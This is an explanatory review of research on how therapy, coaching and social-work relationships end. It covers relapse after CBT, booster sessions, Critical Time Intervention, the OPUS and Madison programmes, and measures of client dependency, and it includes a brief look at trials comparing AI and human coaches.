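Rabinowitz and colleagues found only two studies that measured how much time endings take. In one, by De Bosset and Styrsky, planned endings took up about 8 percent of the therapy, and other kinds of ending got little or no time. In the other, the study of 233 American therapists, the figure was about 17 percent, which its researchers think may be too low. At 8 percent, Ruth's ending would take one or two sessions instead of three. Theoretical writers on long psychoanalytic treatments have proposed endings of six months to two years, without supporting data.

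Therapists also differ in when they first bring up the ending. In one study, half the therapists had told clients about it within the first three sessions. In another, most trainees waited until four to eight weeks before the end.

### The open door

Most therapists don't present the goodbye as final. In De Bosset and Styrsky's study, 78 percent had an open-door policy, the highest figure in the review. Hardy and Woodhouse cite a 1992 study in which 69.9 percent of therapists used the final session to invite the client to come back if necessary. Psychoanalytic therapists were less likely than others to do so.

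Many clients contact their therapist again after therapy ends. Rabinowitz and colleagues report a study in which two thirds of patients did so within three years. Some visited briefly, and others phoned or wrote. In another study, about a quarter of the therapists had contacted former clients themselves.

Not all of these contacts are relapses. A client may write to say that she got the job, and clients who were satisfied with their therapy are more willing to return to it. But the patients in the three-year study mainly got in touch about issues related to the ending, which suggests that the last session had left some of them with things to resolve. It's plausible that inviting clients to get back in touch also makes it easier for them to leave, since Ruth risks less by stopping if she knows she can call. However, these studies didn't compare therapists who offered this with therapists who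 didn't.

### Do good endings cause good results?

Most of the evidence that links good endings to good outcomes is correlational. In *The Termination Phase* (2016), a fuller report of the study of 233 therapists, each therapist recalled one client and rated their relationship during the ending phase, how well that phase went and how well the whole treatment turned out. The ratings were positively correlated, but a therapist who remembers a case fondly will probably rate everything about it highly.

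As with mutual endings, success in therapy may also make the ending go well, because it gives client and therapist gains to review and be proud of. According to the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's overview, therapists attach more importance to the ending in successful cases and share more of their own reactions. Rabinowitz and colleagues report that clients who feel therapy has failed avoid talking about the end. So even if preparation had no effect, researchers would still find that well-prepared clients do better.

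Rabinowitz and colleagues nevertheless write that raising the ending in advance "leads to better patient outcomes", a stronger claim than correlations can support. One study in their review offers weak evidence against it, because clients saw their therapists the same way whether or not the therapists had mentioned the ending in the first session.

To test preparation properly, researchers would take clients who had all improved and agreed to stop, and randomly assign them different amounts of preparation within the same total number of sessions. They could hardly ask therapists to skip the preparation that their ethics code requires, but they could compare one session of it with three. The closest existing experiments add more therapy after the main treatment.

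### How many people relapse?

Strictly, a relapse is the return of the treated episode and a recurrence is a new episode, but most studies count both as relapse.

*Reducing relapse and recurrence in unipolar depression* (2007) pooled 28 studies with 1,880 adults. Of those who got better in cognitive therapy, the form of CBT that concentrates on changing thoughts, 29 percent became depressed again within a year of stopping and 54 percent within two years. *Durability of treatment effects following internet‐delivered cognitive behavioural therapy* cites two-year relapse rates after CBT of 18.5 to 46.5 percent for depression and 13 to 42 percent for anxiety. In *Incidence of Major Depressive Disorder Relapse*, a review of studies in primary care, the average for CBT was 42 percent, but the studies differed so much that the average is a poor guide for any one clinic. On these figures, Daniel,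 who has just recovered from depression, has roughly a one in five to one in two chance of relapsing within two years.

The treatment aims to make people their own therapists. Whether those figures are discouraging depends on how the same people would have done otherwise. *Randomized Trial of Behavioral Activation, Cognitive Therapy, and Antidepressant Medication* (Dobson, Hollon and colleagues, 2008) followed 106 adults who had responded to 16 weeks of treatment for depression. Thirty had received cognitive therapy, and 27 had received behavioural activation, which gets people doing more of what gives them pleasure or a sense of mastery. Both groups then stopped treatment. The other 49 had taken an antidepressant, and the researchers randomly assigned them either to continue it or to switch unknowingly to a placebo.

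Over the next year, people on the dummy pill relapsed more than those in the other three groups. The advantage over the dummy pill was clear for cognitive therapy, but for behavioural activation it was slightly smaller and could have been chance. The former therapy patients did at least as well as people who were still taking the drug. In the second year, the remaining medication patients stopped taking it too, and the former therapy patients had fewer new episodes than they did.

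This is the best evidence here that some of the benefit of therapy lasts after the sessions end, but it isn't conclusive. The groups were small, with 21 to 30 people each, and only people who had responded to treatment could enter the follow-up. About two thirds of those assigned to either therapy qualified, but only half of those assigned to the drug did, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But the cognitive therapy patients started the follow-up with more remaining symptoms than the medication patients, which should have put them at a disadvantage. The trial also tested whole treatments, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the way they ended.

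### Do extra sessions prevent relapse?

*Psychological interventions to prevent relapse in anxiety and depression* (Krijnen-de Bruin, Scholten and colleagues, 2022) combined 36 randomised trials with 3,729 patients, all of whom had recovered. Some then received preventive therapy, usually about ten sessions of CBT or a mindfulness-based version of it, while the others received their usual care, which was sometimes no treatment. The table shows how many relapsed.

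| Patients and length of follow-up | With preventive therapy | Without | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, up to 2 years | 34.7% | 47.2% | Yes |
| Depression, more than 2 years | 49.6% | 70.0% | Yes |
| Depression, everyone staying on medication, up to 2 years | 26.9% | 31.9% | Yes |
| Depression, everyone staying on medication, more than 2 years | 34.2% | 43.4% | No |
| Anxiety, already off medication (one trial, 21 months) | 5.2% | 18.4% | Yes |
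| Anxiety, coming off medication (one trial) | 67% | 65% | No |

The first row is the best supported, with 21 comparisons and 2,715 patients. It amounts to one fewer relapse for every eight people treated. The researchers found signs that some trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished, but correcting for this changed the estimate only slightly. *The effect of CBT and its modifications for relapse prevention*, which pooled 16 trials, found more favourable results for the first year. CBT roughly halved the rate of new episodes, while mindfulness-based therapy helped only people who had been depressed at least three times before.

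Only two trials cover anxiety, which is Ruth's problem, and their results conflict. Krijnen-de Bruin and colleagues suspect that professionals worry less about relapse in anxiety because they believe the effects of treatment last.

These trials compare more therapy with less, so the benefit might come from what the sessions taught or simply from continuing to see someone. Krijnen-de Bruin and colleagues say they can't tell which. There are hints that content matters. In *Reducing relapse and recurrence in unipolar depression*, continuing cognitive therapy did better than both assessment alone and other active treatments, though its advantage over the active treatments was about half as large. In the newer analysis, longer programmes did no better than shorter ones, which would be odd if contact alone protected people.

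If people stayed well mainly because of contact with their therapist, they should get worse when it stops, and in one trial they did. *Assessing the preventive effects of cognitive therapy following relief of depression* (2007) reanalysed two years of data from 79 people with recurrent depression who had got better in cognitive therapy. The trial randomly assigned 39 of them to ten more sessions over eight months and 40 to stop therapy. During the months of extra sessions, the first group's risk of being depressed was 18 percent of the second group's.

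That comparison overstates the benefit of the extra sessions, because it compares people still in therapy with people whose therapy had just ended. In both groups, the risk of depression rose for a while after treatment stopped, but the rise came months later in the group with extra sessions. When the researchers extended the comparison to 74 weeks to include both rises, that group's risk was 43 percent of the other group's. From week 75 to week 101, it was 54 percent.

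So the extra sessions seem to have delayed some relapses and prevented others. The researchers could not say why the risk rises. People may become anxious about having to cope alone, or the therapy may have been suppressing symptoms that had never fully gone away. The sample was small and came from a single site, and some patients had other treatment along the way. Still, the result is a reason to check on people some months after the last session, when the temporary rise has passed, as well as at the end. It also gives some support to tapering, which lets the therapist notice a rise while there are still sessions left.

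Extra sessions don't always help, as Hlynsson, Kristjánsson and colleagues (2025) found in a Swedish study, *Evaluating the necessity of booster sessions in relapse prevention for depression*. Their 262 participants had just finished an online treatment for depression, based on either behavioural activation or exercise. The researchers offered 119 of them eight weekly booster sessions, which covered challenging negative thoughts, relaxation, mindfulness, physical activity, sleep and setting goals. The other 143 got none. Over the next two years, interviewers who didn't know which group each participant had been in phoned them about every three months.

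The boosters made no detectable difference to how often interviewers found depression. Across all eight rounds, they found it in 34 of 594 interviews with the booster group (5.7 percent) and in 42 of 669 with the group without boosters (6.3 percent). The group without boosters did significantly better on the monthly questionnaires, though the researchers doubt that this difference matters clinically.

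Hlynsson and colleagues report that more than 95 percent of each group were free of depression at the end, but that figure covers only the 143 of the original 262 participants who were interviewed in the last round. The others may have done worse. The trial also had only about half the 500 participants it needed to detect a modest effect. The boosters came in the eight weeks straight after treatment, when few people had had time to forget what they had learned, so they are a weak test of the check-up a CBT therapist might arrange six months later.

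Another trial suggests that boosters can fail simply because clients keep most of their gains without them. *Effectiveness of a blended booster programme* tested boosters after CBT for fatigue in people with multiple sclerosis and found no significant benefit at one year. Without boosters, average fatigue rose only from 30.9 to 32.6 over about eight months. If boosters work only where gains would otherwise slip, therapists should offer them to people at high risk rather than to everyone. The mindfulness result fits this idea, since only people with three or more past episodes benefited. But Krijnen-de Bruin and colleagues found no link between the benefit and the number of past episodes a trial required for entry, so the case for targeting is unproven.

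The people at greatest risk of relapse may be the least likely to accept booster sessions. Hlynsson and colleagues cite research in which the people who were keen on boosters had milder symptoms to begin with.

### Do people who use the skills stay well?

If CBT lasts because clients learn to be their own therapists, those who keep using the skills should relapse less. Several studies of face-to-face therapy fit this prediction. Eilert and colleagues cite research linking more practice after treatment with fewer relapses and less depression and anxiety later. Strunk, Adler and Hollars reported in 2013 that clients' cognitive therapy skills predicted how their thinking reacted to a sad mood after treatment. This reaction is not itself a relapse, but the skills should matter at that point because a low mood that sets off the old thoughts could grow into a new episode.

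All these findings have the same weakness as the studies of good endings. Someone who feels well has more energy to plan pleasant activities and question gloomy thoughts, so feeling well may cause people to use the skills.

One way to separate the two is to measure both repeatedly and see which changes first. Eilert and colleagues did this, using data from 206 people who had finished an eight-week online CBT programme in England's public therapy service. At 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, participants filled in questionnaires on depression, anxiety and daily functioning. They also reported how often in the past week they had done twelve things that CBT teaches, such as stopping an unhelpful thought or planning something pleasant, which gave a total score between 0 and 48.

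They kept using the skills, and their average score stayed at about 23 all year. At any given point, people who used the skills more also had fewer symptoms and functioned better. But using them more at one point did not reliably predict feeling better three months later. It did once, when people who scored 10 points higher on skill use at three months scored about 1 point lower on the 21-point anxiety scale at six months. However, more skill use at nine months predicted slightly worse functioning at twelve. For depression, the data fitted best if feeling better led people to use the skills more, not the reverse.

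This is weak evidence against the simple version of the theory. Three months is a long gap if a skill works within hours, and another study, which questioned patients every day during a two-week group treatment, found that skill use came before improvement. Some of Eilert's participants had also said in interviews that they used particular skills when they felt bad. If many people do that, heavy use will sometimes reflect distress, which would hide any benefit in the averages.

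The questionnaire also measured how often people used the skills, not how well. A client who constantly questioned gloomy thoughts but did it badly would get a high score. Ruth, a year after her last session, might get a low one because she no longer needs the skills to drive to work on the motorway.

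## How do coaches and social workers plan to become unnecessary?

A helper can become unnecessary when the client has learned to manage alone, as Ruth did with the motorway, or when other people have taken over the helper's role. Coaches mostly rely on the client learning. Social workers more often have to find someone else to take over, since a client who is ill, poor and newly housed may need support for years. Both professions have methods that set the end date before the work begins.

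### The coaching contract

Amira has just become a manager and still rewrites her team's monthly report at night. She hires a coach, and they agree to meet six times over five months, with a review after the third session. Her goal is to leave the report to her team. She and the coach will consider the goal met if she lets two reports in a row go out without rewriting them.

The International Coaching Federation's *2025 ICF Core Competencies* (2025), which draws on data from nearly 3,000 coaches, calls for an agreement of this kind. Besides the goals and the duration, coach and client should settle the fees, the schedule and the terms of termination. They should also decide how to measure success, and revisit the agreement when necessary to check that the coaching meets the client's needs. They can choose how many sessions to have and when to review them.

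If Amira's employer is paying, it has a say in the agreement too. That can complicate the ending, because the employer may be satisfied once the reports arrive on time, while Amira wants to stop working at night.

The review in session three gives them both a chance to stop early. If Amira has already let two reports go, they can finish there or agree on a new goal. A new goal is fine, but adding one at every review can stretch six sessions into two years.

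### Learning to coach oneself

Some therapists aim for the client to become her own therapist, and coaches have a similar aim. According to *What Do Team Coaches Experience at the End of a Client Relationship?* (Hanley-Browne, 2021), the stated end goal of coaching is typically a client who trusts her own abilities and can act independently.

Coaches mostly ask questions, which is supposed to teach clients to manage without them. In the first session, Amira's coach asks what she wants from the hour, how she will know she has got it, what stands in the way, what she is willing to try and who will check that she did it. Answering these herself lets her practise a routine she can use on later problems, whereas being told to give the report to her deputy would solve only this month's. By session five, she might go through the questions on her own on the train there.

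The federation's list supports this approach. It includes inviting clients to come up with their own ideas and supporting their autonomy in choosing goals, actions and ways of holding themselves to account. But it has no item on checking whether a client can do all this without the coach, and its item on sustaining progress applies only "throughout the coaching engagement".

A coach could step back before the end to check whether the client can use the new skills alone. Hanley-Browne describes research by Hauser on team coaching, in which the coach spends the last stage watching the team use its new skills independently and helping members recognise what they can now do. With a single client such as Amira, the coach might listen while she runs a session herself.

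### Closing a coaching engagement

In the last session, Amira and her coach compare what has happened with the measures they agreed at the start. They talk about what helped, what she will do when she next feels like opening the report at 11 p.m., and which colleague she could ask to check on her in three months. The federation's list covers very little of this. Only one of its 68 items is about closing the relationship, which the coach should do in a way that respects the client and the coaching experience.

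In 2010 the coaching researcher Elaine Cox argued for planning the ending earlier, using a phrase that Hanley-Browne quotes: "last things first to end well". She meant that a good ending depends on how the relationship begins, which is also Barnett's reason for agreeing on goals at the start of therapy.

There is little research on how coaching ends. Hanley-Browne found this gap in team coaching and cites de Haan and Gannon, who noticed it in one-to-one coaching, although they say that people have fairly intense feelings at that stage. Hanley-Browne interviewed six experienced team coaches, whom she found through referrals. Her study can show what coaches think about when they leave a team, but she didn't interview the teams or measure how they did afterwards.

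Coaches also seem to get little training in endings. In Coaching at Work's *Finishing Touches*, four coaches agree that their courses spent very little time on how to end coaching. Olivera and colleagues made a similar complaint about courses for therapists. Nobody appears to have compared clients who had a planned closing session with clients whose coaching just stopped, so the self-coaching ideal rests on a plausible theory and on coaches' experience.

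### Did trials of AI coaches measure anything afterwards?

The best-known comparison of human and AI coaches, *Comparing artificial intelligence and human coaching goal attainment efficacy*, uses two randomised trials. In one, some participants had a human coach and others had none, and the other repeated this design with a chatbot as the coach. After ten months, both coached groups had made significantly more progress towards their goals than their control groups. The effects were almost the same size, at 0.265 for the human coaches and 0.269 for the chatbot on a scale from 0 to 1.

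This is good evidence that a chatbot can help people pursue a goal. It is weaker evidence that chatbots and human coaches do equally well, because no one was randomly assigned to one or the other. The ten-month scores come from the end of the studies, so they don't show whether people in either group kept pursuing their goals afterwards.

The researchers explain their result with goal theory, which holds that people achieve more when their goals are clear and challenging, when they get regular feedback and when they have made a commitment to someone. A chatbot can supply all of that. But if Amira leaves the report alone because a chatbot asks her about it every Friday, she may go back to rewriting it when the questions stop, unless she has learned to ask herself. Her scores while she was getting help would be the same either way, as with Ruth's two chatbots, which is why the later scores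 matter.

Other studies measure even less of what comes later. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human coaches*, participants chose a goal for the next month and had one 60-minute session with either a human or a simulated AI coach. They completed a survey right after the session, and some gave an interview two weeks later, so data collection ended before the month was over. *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach*, a review of the field, describes a Danish experiment with a robot that recited prewritten lines. People coached by the robot felt more confident than a control group that they would keep up their new behaviour, but people probably don't predict their own behaviour best right after an encouraging conversation.

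*Systematic review exploring human, AI, and hybrid health coaching* found 13 studies of AI coaches. Most of the coaches were available around the clock. Eleven imitated human coaching in short text sessions, and three also let people ask for help whenever they liked. When a coach is always available, researchers have to decide for themselves when the coaching has ended.

### Task-centred practice

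Social workers have had a method with a fixed ending since 1972, when the American scholars William Reid and Laura Epstein set it out in *Task-Centered Casework*. The method grew out of an experiment that Reid ran with Ann Shyne in the 1960s. Families at a New York agency got either a short course of about eight interviews or open-ended help that could last a year and a half. The families with the short course did at least as well.

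A single father, Leon, might see a social worker because he is behind on his rent and his son has stopped going to school. In the first meetings, he says what is troubling him, and together they choose at most three problems to work on. They also agree on when the work will end, typically after six to twelve sessions over a few months.

Then they divide each problem into tasks. Leon will phone his landlord by Thursday and offer to repay £20 a week. The social worker has tasks too, such as finding out whether he can claim help with the rent. If Leon is dreading the phone call, they rehearse it. At the next session they go through what each of them did. If Leon didn't phone, they work out what stopped him and change the task.

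In the last session, Leon and the social worker review the problems they chose at the start, and Leon plans how to handle any that remain. By then he has gone through the same cycle perhaps eight times, so he can use the method on problems the social worker never heard about.

The deadline also forces them to leave some problems out. Leon may have a difficult relationship with his mother, but if it isn't one of the three problems, they don't start on it in week seven. Sometimes they will need to extend the work anyway, as happened in many of the cases Anne Fortune studied.

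Task-centred practice suits problems that a person can name and divide into steps. It is a poor fit for someone with schizophrenia who leaves a psychiatric hospital with no home and no one to call. Ten sessions won't end that person's need for help, but a social worker can try to keep them from depending on one particular helper.

### How Critical Time Intervention hands a client over

Critical Time Intervention (CTI) gives a social worker or case manager a set period, originally nine months, to hand a client's support over to other people. *Supporting Vulnerable People During Challenging Transitions* (Manuel, Nizza and colleagues, 2022) traces it to the mid-1980s, when homelessness was rising sharply in New York and other large American cities. The "critical time" is the period just after someone leaves a shelter, hospital or prison, when the old support has stopped and no one has yet replaced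 it.

The worker does most at the beginning and then withdraws in stages. This is the schedule that de Vet, Beijersbergen and colleagues (2017), in *Critical Time Intervention for Homeless People Making the Transition to Community Living*, give for a Dutch version:

| Period | What the worker does | Time with the client |
|---|---|---|
| Before the move | Gets to know the client in the shelter | About 10 hours in total |
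| Months 1 to 3, transition | Visits the client at home, picks priorities and finds people and services to help | About 3 hours a week |
| Months 4 to 6, try-out | Watches how the new support works and repairs what doesn't | About 2 hours a week |
| Months 7 to 9, transfer of care | Makes final adjustments, completes the handover and says goodbye | 30 to 60 minutes a week |

Suppose Victor, who has schizophrenia, is moving from a shelter to a flat. He and his worker choose up to three areas that matter most for keeping the flat, such as his rent, his medication and his relationship with his sister. In the first phase, the worker goes with him to the clinic, helps him set up the rent payments and meets his sister.

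In month five, Victor misses an appointment. The worker could fetch him, but the try-out phase is meant to show whether the clinic and his sister can cope. So the worker waits to see whether the clinic phones his sister. If it doesn't, the worker gets the clinic to put her number on file. Near the end, everyone meets to agree who will do what afterwards.

*Interventions to improve discharge from acute adult mental health inpatient care* describes interviews with 12 people who deliver CTI. They thought its success depended on three relationships: between worker and client, between worker and main supporter, and between supporter and client. Only the relationship between supporter and client continues after month nine. A worker who gets on well with both Victor and his sister has still not handed over his support if the two aren't speaking to each other when the worker leaves.

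The fixed end also seems to change how workers behave. In a focus group cited by de Vet and colleagues, Dutch CTI workers said that in their usual case management, nobody knew at the start how long the help would last, and case managers had got used to taking over clients' tasks and finishing them. When they had only nine months, they instead helped the client get someone in his own network to assist. These are the workers' own impressions, but it makes sense that a helper with no end date has less reason to teach clients to do tasks themselves.

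### What happened after the CTI worker left

*Preventing recurrent homelessness among mentally ill men* (Susser, 1997) reports the original trial of CTI. Ninety-six men with severe mental illness were moving from a shelter into housing. Half got nine months of CTI on top of the usual services, and the other half got the usual services alone. Over 18 months, the men with CTI spent an average of 30 nights homeless, and the others spent 91. The gap between the groups did not shrink in the nine months after the CTI workers left.

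*Cost-Effectiveness of Critical Time Intervention to Reduce Homelessness* (2003) divides the results of the same trial into two halves, with slightly different totals because it adjusts every man's record to 540 nights. It counts nights that were not homeless, so subtracting its figures from 270 gives the homeless nights in each half:

| Average homeless nights per man | CTI | Usual services only |
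|---|---|---|
| First nine months, with a CTI worker for one group | 11 | 35 |
| Second nine months, after the worker had left | 21 | 56 |

After CTI ended, the men who had received it spent nearly twice as many nights homeless as before. But the increase was larger among the other men, so the difference between the groups grew from about 24 nights to 35. If the researchers had looked only at the CTI group, they might have concluded that the handover had failed.

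These results call for some caution, partly because CTI was compared with sparse services, which are easier to beat than good ones. Men without CTI got referrals and could contact their shelter case manager for 90 days, but the case managers didn't visit them or arrange anything beyond the original plan. The researchers also counted nights in jail as not homeless, and two men in the CTI group spent almost the whole study in prison. The cost results were similar, though mostly somewhat weaker, when the researchers left out jail time.

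The programme cost $3,769 per man in 1992 dollars. The total public cost of supporting each man over 18 months was about $52,000 in both groups, so CTI provided 58 more nights off the streets for very little extra money.

A second New York trial followed 150 formerly homeless people after they left psychiatric hospitals. *Effectiveness of interventions to reduce homelessness* reports that about 19 percent became homeless with usual services and 5 percent with CTI. *The effectiveness of case management interventions for the homeless* specifies that this difference comes from the last 18 weeks of the 18-month study, when a lasting effect should show. Over the full 18 months, the difference was not statistically significant.

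The odds of homelessness in those last weeks were 78 percent lower with CTI, but the plausible range is wide, from 12 to 94 percent lower. *Effectiveness of interventions to reduce homelessness* rates the certainty of this evidence as low. *Critical Time Intervention*, an American appraisal of the two New York trials, rates the evidence more favourably, calling both trials well conducted and reporting that CTI reduced the likelihood of homelessness by more than 60 percent.

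Manuel and colleagues report that, in the hospital trial, people who had met their CTI worker at least three times before leaving had an even larger reduction in homelessness, about tenfold. The reviewers take this as support for starting early, though the trial did not randomly assign the number of meetings. The review also reports that people who had received CTI spent fewer days back in psychiatric hospital in the nine months after it ended.

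### Where CTI made less difference

Manuel and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of CTI, ten of them randomised. Six measured housing, and five of those found better results. Several of the reviewers had developed or tested CTI themselves. Their table of studies shows that in four of the 13, researchers stopped measuring when the help ended, so those four can't show whether any benefits lasted.

The Dutch trial was the only housing study that found no benefit. De Vet and colleagues randomly assigned 183 people leaving shelters to CTI or to the shelters' ordinary aftercare. They had planned to compare how many became homeless again, but nobody was homeless at nine months, so they compared days in stable housing instead and found no difference. The Netherlands has a great deal of social housing and evicts people slowly, and much of the ordinary aftercare was generous, sometimes lasting more than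 two years.

CTI did improve the support people got from their families, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. It also reduced distress among those who had little support from friends. The workers brought in other helpers, as the model requires. Among people still receiving services at nine months, 71 percent of the CTI group often or always had help from other professionals, compared with 45 percent of the others.

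CTI workers had more trouble leaving. In the last three months, when they should mostly have been watching from a distance, 29 percent of clients still met their worker at least once a week, compared with 26 percent in ordinary aftercare, which had no deadline. The trial ended at nine months, as CTI did, so it can't show what happened when those weekly visits stopped.

A short deadline may suit some purposes better than others. Shaw, Conover and colleagues tested a version of critical time intervention for men leaving English prisons that ended about six weeks after release, in *Critical time Intervention for Severely mentally ill Prisoners (CrISP)* (2017). Manuel and colleagues report that the intervention improved continuity of mental health care, which mainly requires someone to introduce the man to a new team. Six weeks seems less likely to be enough time to rebuild a family relationship.

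CTI has not clearly made people healthier or less isolated. *The effectiveness of case management interventions for the homeless* found little effect on mental health. *Effectiveness of Interventions for Meaningful Activity Participation in Homelessness* reviews a study in which people who had received CTI were no more involved in their communities than people who had not. Victor could keep his flat and his clinic appointments and still spend most days alone.

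*Assessing fidelity to Critical Time Intervention (CTI) for homeless-experienced persons* describes how 32 aftercare programmes for American veterans adopted CTI between 2022 and 2024. Checking on people later can be the hardest part of studying CTI. *Critical time intervention for people leaving prison at risk of homelessness* describes a recent pilot in England and Wales in which 34 of the 37 men researchers approached agreed to take part, but only six provided follow-up data.

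### When the programme stopped and the gains went with it

In the 1970s, a team in Madison, Wisconsin, tried treating people with severe mental illness in the community instead of in hospital. *Alternative to the hospital* (1975), an early report, explains the idea. The team thought that patients kept returning to hospital because they were dependent and lacked the skills to cope outside it, and that they would become more autonomous if staff taught them those skills in the places where they would use them. A CBT therapist gives Ruth homework to do on the motorway for much the same reason.

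Leonard Stein and Mary Ann Test published the main results in 1980. During the 14 months of the programme, patients needed far less time in hospital and managed better in the community than those given conventional treatment. When the programme stopped, many of these gains faded and hospital use rose sharply. Stein and Test concluded that such help should be comprehensive and ongoing.

This is the clearest case in which an ending caused people to lose what they had gained. It is also evidence against the theory behind the programme. If patients had stayed out of hospital mainly because of skills they had learned, most of the benefit should have continued after the staff stopped helping them. It seems more likely that much of it came from the staff's continuing support.

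The Madison programme became the model for assertive community treatment, in which a team of nurses, psychiatrists, social workers and others visits people with severe mental illness at home, often for as long as they need it. *Pilot study results from the assertive community treatment transitional intervention program* notes that specialists still disagree about whether the treatment has to be open-ended.

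There isn't much research on people who move on from assertive community treatment. Finnerty, Manuel and colleagues (2014), in *Clinicians’ Perceptions of Challenges and Strategies of Transition from Assertive Community Treatment*, studied how clinicians see the move to lighter care, rather than how patients fare. Robert Rosenheck and Deborah Dennis reported in 2001 that homeless Americans who left the treatment for other services kept their gains in mental health, substance use and housing. However, the treatment teams had chosen whom to move on, presumably people who seemed ready, whereas the Madison programme stopped for everyone.

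### OPUS and early care for psychosis

OPUS, a Danish programme for people with a first episode of psychosis, is the largest test of whether intensive help at the start can be enough. Between 1998 and 2000, researchers randomly assigned 547 patients to two years of OPUS or to standard treatment. OPUS teams had one member of staff for every ten patients, compared with one for every 20 to 30 in standard treatment. The teams visited patients at home, worked with their families and taught social skills.

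According to *Community Interventions to Promote Mental Health and Social Equity*, the team expected the benefits to last because patients would learn early how to manage their illness. At two years, OPUS patients had fewer symptoms and less trouble with drugs and alcohol, and *Efficacy of Community Treatments for Schizophrenia and Other Psychotic Disorders* reports that they had spent 22 percent fewer days in hospital. *20-year neurocognitive development following a schizophrenia spectrum disorder* describes how they then moved to the same treatment as everyone else.

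Three years later, the clinical advantages had gone, though OPUS patients were still less likely to be living in an institution (summarised in *The effect of five years versus two years of specialised assertive intervention*, Melau, Jeppesen and colleagues, 2011). At ten years, most of the remaining differences had faded. At 20 years, Nordentoft (2023), in *Implementation of Early Intervention Services (OPUS) in Denmark*, found no significant differences, but could interview only 164 of the original 547 patients.

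These results are less alarming than the ones from Madison. A difference between two groups can disappear because the treated patients get worse or because the others catch up, and people with psychosis often improve over several years. A patient who had two better years from age 22 also still benefited from them, even if she was no better off than the other patients at 27.

The Danish researchers then tested whether a later ending would help. They randomly assigned patients who had finished two years of OPUS to either three more years of it or standard treatment. The main results, published in 2017, showed no clear benefit for negative symptoms, such as withdrawal and lack of motivation, possibly because the comparison group also got a good deal of care. In a similar trial in Montreal, patients who got three extra years stayed free of symptoms for longer.

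A longer programme may help some patients more than others. *The effect of duration of untreated psychosis and treatment delay* looked separately at 79 people in the Danish trial who had been ill for less than three months before treatment. They tended to do better with the longer programme, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

### What separates the endings that held?

A fixed end date doesn't explain the results, because OPUS had one and its advantage in symptoms still faded. Teaching skills doesn't explain the results either, because the Madison and OPUS teams both taught skills and expected them to last.

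A more promising explanation is what happened to the work the helpers had been doing. The Madison and OPUS teams did most of it themselves until their programmes ended. OPUS patients then moved to a service where each staff member had two or three times as many patients. A CTI worker, by contrast, spends nine months getting other people to do the work, and has three of those months to find out whether they do it. If Victor's clinic forgets to phone his sister in month five, the CTI worker is still there to notice.

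Some evidence from the New York hospital trial fits this account. Manuel and colleagues report that CTI improved family relationships and continuity of care there, and that both were linked to less time back in hospital. But they conclude that nobody yet knows how CTI works. No trial has given people the same help and then randomly assigned them to a sudden ending or a gradual handover.

CTI and OPUS also had different aims. Once Victor has a lease and his rent leaves his account automatically, he can keep the flat without doing anything new each week, whereas psychosis can return even in someone who did everything right. CTI has never shown a lasting effect on symptoms in general, so it hasn't succeeded where OPUS failed.

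Timing could also explain part of the contrast. The New York researchers stopped tracking the men nine months after the CTI workers left, while the OPUS researchers first reported faded gains three years after their programme ended. Homeless nights among the New York men had already nearly doubled by the second half of the study. The researchers didn't count them in the third year, when the sister might have moved away or the clinic closed.

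## Do people become dependent on a helper, and does it harm them?

The Madison team blamed its patients' returns to hospital partly on dependence. Some clinicians have warned that ordinary psychotherapy can make clients dependent too, while others think clients need to rely on someone for a while before they can manage alone. Testing either view requires a measure of care dependency, which is how much a client feels they rely on the helper or the treatment.

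### The Care Dependency Questionnaire

Geurtzen, Keijsers and colleagues (2018), in *Patients’ care dependency in mental health care*, knew of no questionnaire that did this directly, so they wrote one. They tried it on patients of a large Dutch mental health service and got usable answers from 742 outpatients, about a quarter of those they had contacted. They called the form "Therapy experience" because the words "care dependency" might have put people on their guard. Patients rated each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (fully agree). The final version has 18 statements in three subscales:

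| Subscale | Statements | Sample statement | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissive dependency | 5 | "I need advice from my therapist when I have to make a decision" | 4.05 |
| Need for contact | 4 | "I dread ending the contact with my therapist at the end of the treatment" | 4.31 |
| Lack of perceived alternatives | 9 | "Only my therapist can help me with my problems" | 4.19 |

The averages are all close to 4, the middle of the scale.

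The researchers dropped two groups of statements. One was about closeness, such as feeling that the therapist understands you, which they decided was part of a healthy relationship. The other was about passivity in sessions, which had more to do with a dependent personality than with dependence on the treatment. So Ruth could be very fond of her therapist without scoring as dependent, as long as she didn't dread the last session.

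Half of the 18 statements are about alternatives, so a high total mostly means that a client sees no other way to cope. Agreement with the statement "I am dependent on my treatment" also correlated most strongly with this subscale, at 0.60, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlations for the other two subscales were 0.40 and 0.44.

Geurtzen and colleagues suggest that treatment might produce this feeling by making other sources of help seem less appealing, much as people in a romantic relationship tend to rate other possible partners as less attractive. Suppose Ruth's sister used to sit beside her on difficult drives. After two months with a skilled listener, Ruth finds her sister's encouragement clumsy and stops asking her along, so when therapy ends she has less help than she had before it started.

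That would be a harm, but the evidence for it is weak. Patients who saw fewer alternatives reported less support from friends and family, but the correlation was only −0.12. The causation could also run the other way, since someone with few friends has fewer alternatives. A proper test would be to ask people how much they value their friends' help before therapy starts and again some months into it.

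Some patients may also be right that they have no alternatives. More than four in five had been in treatment before, and over half of those patients had been through three or more earlier treatments. Someone whose earlier treatments all failed might reasonably agree that only the current one can help. The questionnaire can't distinguish that person from someone who has stopped noticing other available help.

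### Worse symptoms and better relationships

As Geurtzen and colleagues expected, more dependent patients had somewhat worse symptoms (a correlation of 0.21) and less confidence, hope and sense of control (−0.22). But they also reported a better working relationship with their therapist (correlations of about 0.3), which was surprising because a good working relationship usually predicts a good outcome.

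Each patient answered only once, and the patients were at very different stages of treatment. A quarter had had 15 sessions or fewer, and another quarter more than 173. More severe symptoms could have made patients more dependent on their therapists, or the dependence could have kept them unwell.

In *Investigating Care Dependency and Its Relation to Outcome (ICARE)*, Glanert, Sürig and colleagues (2021) followed 100 patients through eight weeks of an intensive day programme for depression in Lübeck, Germany. The patients filled in the questionnaire about their individual therapist in weeks 2, 4, 6 and 8, and rated their depression every week on a scale from 0 to 27.

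Dependency fell on all three subscales, most for lack of perceived alternatives (0.70 standard deviations) and least for need for contact (0.33). Patients seem to have begun to see other ways of coping sooner than they stopped wanting to see the therapist. This is encouraging for planning an ending, since a client can be sorry to say goodbye and still know where else to turn.

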